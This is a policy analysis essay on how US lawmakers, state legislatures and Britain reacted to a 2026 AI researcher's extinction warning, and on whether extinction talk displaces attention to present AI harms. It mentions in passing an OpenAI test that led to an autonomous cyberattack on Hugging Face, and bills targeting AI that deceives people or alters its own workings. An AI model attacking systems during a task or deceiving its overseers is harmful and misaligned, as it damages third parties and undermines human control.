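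The two channels also overlap. An aide to Jeffries built a program called Caucus Pulse, which paid X for posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists. It went through 114,647 posts in about six weeks, according to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), which summarises a Washington Sun report. After Coxon's resignation, the program recommended that Jeffries pursue hearings "rather than a bill". It also suggested he avoid echoing Coxon's concerns, because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and never used its material. Even so, the program shows how an aide may first see an article as a reporter's post on X, among colleagues' reactions, which makes it hard to say whether the aide is following X or the press.

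X probably started the reaction, and news organisations then spread it and kept it going by asking politicians what they would do. Langer and Gruber found that social media and news organisations played similar roles in the Windrush scandal, though the process took months rather than days. Researchers could test this more thoroughly by recording the minute of each member's first statement and checking whether it linked to Coxon's post, an article, or neither.

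The episode offers little support for the idea that respectful news coverage makes politicians less embarrassed to talk about extinction. Major outlets treated the warning soberly from the first night, so politicians could not have been responding to a shift from mockery to respect. If respectful coverage had that effect, it did so in earlier years. Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session despite the Daily Wire's scorn for Coxon.

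### Incidents, lobbying and an election

The post can't fully explain the response in Congress, because Jan Leike's similar message in 2024 had no comparable effect there. Unlike Leike, Coxon had a senior colleague who publicly agreed that extinction was a real possibility. Circumstances had also changed since 2024.

In July 2026, an OpenAI test had led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) treats such attacks as a main reason for lawmakers' interest. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and planned a subcommittee investigation. He could have asked those questions even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, because they were about an event that had already happened. For other members, the attack may have made Coxon's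 warning easier to believe. In that case, the attack would have helped cause both politicians' and journalists' interest, and the post would have triggered it.

Lobbying had also changed direction. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico report, described IBM and its allies encouraging doubts in Congress about whether advanced AI was dangerous. The Democrat Ted Lieu told Politico that he could not legislate on fear alone and would need to know "what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force on AI with Lieu, called licences for the most advanced systems "the wrong path".

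Both men were sponsoring safety bills before Coxon resigned. Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal to oversee the most advanced AI systems. An advocate praised it on 3 August in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026). Lieu and Moran had written a bill to require a "kill switch", a way for a person to shut an AI system down. The web address of an opinion article from 2 September already refers to a kill switch act. Two years of incidents and briefings could have supplied the specific harm Lieu had asked for, though he may have had other reasons.

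The largest companies were asking for rules too. OpenAI emailed members on 9 September telling them to "act now", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a plan that included mandatory national safety requirements. ControlAI had been briefing members and their staff for more than a year. Members who wanted to respond to Coxon therefore already had draft laws to use and companies willing to be regulated.

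Another consideration was the election on 3 November. In Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), published in April, Lehane said that every politician claims to lead, but "they follow where the voters are". In June, Democrats introduced a series of AI bills under pressure from voters worried about their communities, according to PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026). The same month, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that House Democrats also had a panel working out which AI policies to pursue if they won. Bill Foster of Illinois said that AI was often the top issue when he talked to voters at home.

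The election helps explain why most of the members who spoke were Democrats, though not why the Republicans Luna, Cruz and Hawley did too. Extinction had been hard to use against an opponent. But Republicans controlled both chambers and their leaders were doing little, so Democrats could blame them for inaction without having to settle how likely extinction was.

The best evidence that Coxon's post changed plans in Congress is the bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating. People who knew about the talks told Semafor that his resignation was the main motivation for it. The sources were anonymous and may have had a reason to exaggerate the link, because a response to a famous warning attracts more attention than a bill that senators had wanted anyway. But people close to a bill rarely name one event as its origin, and the negotiators included Thune, the Republican leader in the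 Senate, and Cruz, the chairman of a committee with power over the subject.

### What became of the proposals

Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September. It would ban any system that exceeds human thinking in all areas or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity" (definition quoted in Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. Penalties would go up to 20 years in prison.

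The bill would also ban some AI abilities that are warning signs of superintelligence, such as deceiving people, altering its own workings or helping design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety rules, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. Wimbish and Dayen, by contrast, had already asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws.

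The bill's text mentioned extinction, which goes further than mentioning it in a speech. The bill had almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress, and its sponsors knew that. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

| Proposal | Before Coxon's post? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
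| Kill-switch bill (Lieu and Moran) | Apparently yes | In committee |
| Safety bill (Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune) | Apparently not | Not law |
| House select committee on AI | Unclear | Left to the next Congress |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Unclear; public in September | Not law |
| Independent testing of advanced models (Trahan) | Unclear | Planned for January |

The select committee, a temporary panel with members from both parties, was the easiest proposal to carry out because the House can create one without the Senate or the president. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested one after the warnings, and Lieu had pressed the idea on Democratic leaders in private. Jeffries was reportedly open to it but had not decided by 11 September. Members of existing committees worried about losing their authority over AI. The select committee would be a new institution with the power to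 demand documents and testimony, but its job would be to investigate and recommend. Congress had enacted few of the 85 recommendations made by the bipartisan House task force of 2024.

Democrats won both chambers in November. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report from three days after the vote, listed their plans. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts planned to seek independent tests of leading models and clearer liability for companies whose systems cause harm. Casar wanted AI executives to testify under oath. Chuck Schumer, who was expected to lead the Senate, said his priorities included protecting consumers from the electricity costs of data centres. In October, House Democrats had written to five companies to ask about their security and AI tools that had acted in ways their designers did not intend.

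The election gave Democrats control of committees, which helps them hold hearings more than it helps them pass laws, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) also expected stiff opposition from the administration. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, thought a law was more likely than people assumed, because Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass each year, and because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because traders feared that Congress would slow AI development.

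House Democrats chose Lieu for their leadership team on 18 November (Williams, 2026, *House Democrats Select New Leadership Team for 2027*). That put a sponsor of the kill-switch bill close to the people who decide what the House votes on. But attention was already moving elsewhere. In late November, the chipmaker Nvidia and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dominated a running list of planned investigations (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

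The outgoing majority had not changed course. On 1 December, a House science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI was improving American lives, listed in the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). Three days later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) described Democrats' preparations for January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on kill switches and other subjects were still in committee. It also quoted Sanders, who said that senators were "beginning to wake up" and wondered whether they would do so fast enough.

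Nearly three months after the post, everything Congress had done about extinction was symbolic. Members had made statements, sent letters, drafted bills and prepared committees, but had passed no law restricting advanced AI. Three months is a short time for legislation, especially with an election in the middle, so the lack of a law doesn't show that the warnings will have no effect. If the new House creates the select committee or passes Trahan's tests, the September warnings may deserve some of the credit. It will be hard to say how much, because pressure from voters and companies and the incidents of the summer were also pushing Congress to act.

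### The states had already acted

State legislatures passed binding AI rules before September's wave of publicity, which suggests that politicians don't need publicity on that scale before they will pass them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, adopted before Coxon's post, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*,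 the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

California went further around the time of the resignation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill to have independent organisations assess the risks of new models and another to set up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse described both as recently enacted when reporting on Coxon's warning. California's legislature has to pass most bills by the end of August in an election year, so it had almost certainly approved these before Coxon posted. Neither includes the kill switch from SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom rejected in 2024.

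These laws are substantial because they create duties, deadlines and fines, although they mostly require companies to disclose and check what they are doing and don't forbid them to build anything. They are strong evidence that legislators did not need September's warnings to regulate advanced AI. Earlier coverage, such as that of 2023, may still have influenced them, since state legislators read the news too. Lobbying by AI companies may also help explain the laws. OpenAI was promoting its policies in the states in April because it thought they had a better chance there, and Anthropic had backed state bills on transparency. Newsom was also free to sign laws that Trump would have opposed, so the states may have acted first mainly because nobody blocked them.

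Britain responded later, mostly with statements. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

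The speech came almost twelve weeks after Coxon's post, too late to be a quick reaction to the headlines. Researchers had also worried about self-improving AI since long before the post. The committee is a real institution, but it only coordinates ministers. A separate parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

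## Whether attention to extinction displaces other AI risks

After Jacob Coxon's resignation, several critics on the left argued that Congress was being drawn into the wrong debate, because talk of extinction took attention from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance, and data centres' pollution and power demand. If they are right, news coverage could make politicians more concerned about AI and still leave people less protected from it.

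The argument goes back to the first wave of extinction warnings in 2023, when Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, urged policymakers to concentrate on how people use the technology to hurt others. It has three steps:

1. Politicians can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. Stories about extinction take attention from AI's present harms.
3. Politicians therefore do less about those harms.

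The argument that attention to extinction displaces other AI risks works only if politicians take that time from AI's other harms. Few people dispute that attention is limited, but a hearing on superintelligence might replace one on shipping rather than one on facial recognition, or concern about extinction might lead politicians to spend more time on AI as a whole. The argument also depends on the lost attention making a difference, and an agency may go on enforcing a privacy rule regardless of news coverage.

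### The case for distraction

AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence about smoking by asking for more research. It argues that AI companies found a better defence in talking about future dangers so large that present ones look small. Its best evidence is the timing. The pause letter appeared in March 2023, while European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That September, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

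AlgorithmWatch thinks executives probably noticed how well the extinction story worked, and that politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. It considers this explanation more likely than a plot.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) also sets aside what the executives believe and argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid harms that are already known. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as people in both parties were uniting against data centres and supporting bans on AI in classrooms. Town councils and school boards can act quickly on those issues. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made a similar case two days later and also called the warnings marketing.

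The timing is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. The AI Act became law in 2024 with duties that cover discrimination, and the pressure to weaken it could have come from France and Germany wanting lighter rules for their own AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds a similar gap in the claim that extinction talk brings in hype and investment, which distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper also asks why more investment would make anyone neglect present harms.

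### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the middle step on the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

Participants in three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. The experiments therefore can't show the effect of a mocking headline. Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of harm, how likely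 the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

| Effect of reading extinction headlines | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correction for the number of tests. Blank cells are questions that the study did not ask on that scale.*

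Headlines about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

The second study did find some evidence of displacement. Extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, though the drop just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study was larger and found no such drop, so the earlier result may have been due to chance. Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants also answered right after reading a handful of headlines, and months of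 coverage could have a different effect.

### Why legislators may be different

A finding that voters can worry about two AI risks at once doesn't show that a legislature can work on both. A study participant can rate both job losses and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free hearing date has to choose between them. Legislators also have few aides who understand AI, and an aide who spends a week on superintelligence has one less week for biased hiring software.

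*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It says that the experiments are evidence against a simple kind of distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

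The experiments are still indirectly reassuring about politicians, because many politicians respond to what they think voters want. If voters keep worrying about jobs and misinformation, those politicians have a reason to keep addressing both.

Attention to one AI harm may even increase concern about others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an online post, accepts that one worry sometimes crowds out another but argues that people should assume claims of crowding out are false unless someone shows otherwise. Its main evidence is Hoes and Gilardi's study, so it adds little about legislatures. The idea is plausible there too, because someone who has started to distrust AI companies over one danger may listen more readily to the next complaint, and audits, liability rules and independent tests can guard against several harms. The total attention paid to AI also isn't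 fixed, since both jobs and other aspects of AI have taken up a growing share of parliamentary speech.

### What happened to other harms in 2023

US politicians still addressed AI's existing harms in the months after the extinction headlines of spring 2023, when any displacement should have been visible. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that October that hypothetical dangers were shifting money and "legislative attention" away from existing ones. But Biden's executive order, signed the same month, covered many of those existing harms, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy, election interference and the labelling of AI content.

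Funding for work on other AI risks also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna is director of research. But grants can take months to arrange, so some of these decisions may predate the headlines about extinction.

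Critics of the extinction warnings seem to have gained an audience from them. Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all won Twitter followers unusually fast around the time of the warnings, perhaps because reporters covering extinction wanted someone to dispute the risk. Google searches for algorithmic bias also rose. In a simple statistical model of the search data, interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and had no clear effect on most other topics. Such a model can easily miss other influences, so this is weak evidence.

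The summit at Bletchley Park fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that they did not mean to play down harms in those areas and that other international and national bodies were already dealing with them. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if those bodies do address the harms.

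### Counting documents by type of risk

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting what politicians work on. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, including bills, laws and executive orders, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An AI model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether the document set out detailed measures against them.

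| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

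AI that pursues its own goals, the risk closest to the extinction argument, appears in fewer than 6 percent of the documents. Nearly five times as many mention privacy. More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination, but the dangerous capabilities category includes people using AI for hacking or weapons.

Critics are right that Washington neglects some present harms, since only two documents contain detailed measures on the environment and only seven on inequality and jobs. But detailed measures on AI with goals of its own are almost as rare, so it is hard to blame the neglect on attention to extinction. Hung and colleagues suggest instead that these harms are neglected because it is difficult to agree on questions about who gains and who loses.

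The count is a limited test of the distraction argument because it pools six years, so it can't show whether the mix changed after the 2023 headlines. It also counts a bill that never advanced the same as an executive order, and mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI.

State governments paid even less attention to AI with its own goals. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports of 18 state committees on AI, nearly all published in 2023 or later. Of these reports, 61 percent mentioned discrimination or toxic content and 44 percent mentioned misinformation. No report mentioned AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, though 48 percent of the research publications used for comparison did.

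Optimism about AI took up much of the space in the state reports. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. In government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and risks 21, and in agriculture the reports named no risks. If anything drew these committees' attention away from present harms, it was probably the hope of economic growth and cheaper government.

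These are counts of documents. Committee time is more limited, so attention to extinction may be more likely to displace other risks in hearings. The best test of the argument would compare how many congressional hearings covered each type of AI risk before and after a wave of extinction coverage, but no one appears to have published such a count.

### Advice to talk about jobs and children

Some people who fear extinction want less talk of it because they think talking about it doesn't work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by people who work for campaign and policy groups, advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and to use the resulting public pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger risks.

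Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and the summit of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

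In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it was fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

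The method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. It also measures what people say would move them. In the focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning message may therefore produce little of the pressure on politicians that Trippenbach and colleagues want.

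This result is hard to reconcile with the distraction argument, because a subject that bores the public should be unlikely to displace other subjects. Both could be true only if extinction interests politicians and journalists much more than it does voters.

### Whether September 2026 bears this out

Less than a year after the message test, Coxon's warning set off what Axios called an online panic. The reaction is strong evidence that people don't simply turn away from the subject.

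It is weaker evidence against the advice itself. An insider giving up a job makes a better story than a campaign slogan, and the summer's cyberattacks gave people the kind of concrete example that Trippenbach and colleagues say a risk needs. They were also concerned with *sustained* mobilisation, which views of a post don't measure. Newsweek reported in December on a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that figure doesn't show which danger they had in mind.

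The panic also did not push other harms off the agenda in Congress. In July, before the warnings, *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) described bills to restrain chatbots, deepfakes and data centres, and others to use AI against childhood cancer and tax fraud. In mid-September the new attention went to bills such as Sanders's ban on superintelligence and a kill switch bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Senators expected none of these to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). By December the pending bills still ranged from copyright and the protection of minors to kill switches.

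Data centres are the best test of Lennard's version of the argument, because Lennard named them among the subjects that talk of extinction would help people ignore. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September, nearly three weeks after Coxon's post, that the only step Congress could plausibly take on AI before the election was a "relatively toothless" measure on what AI's demand for power was costing consumers.
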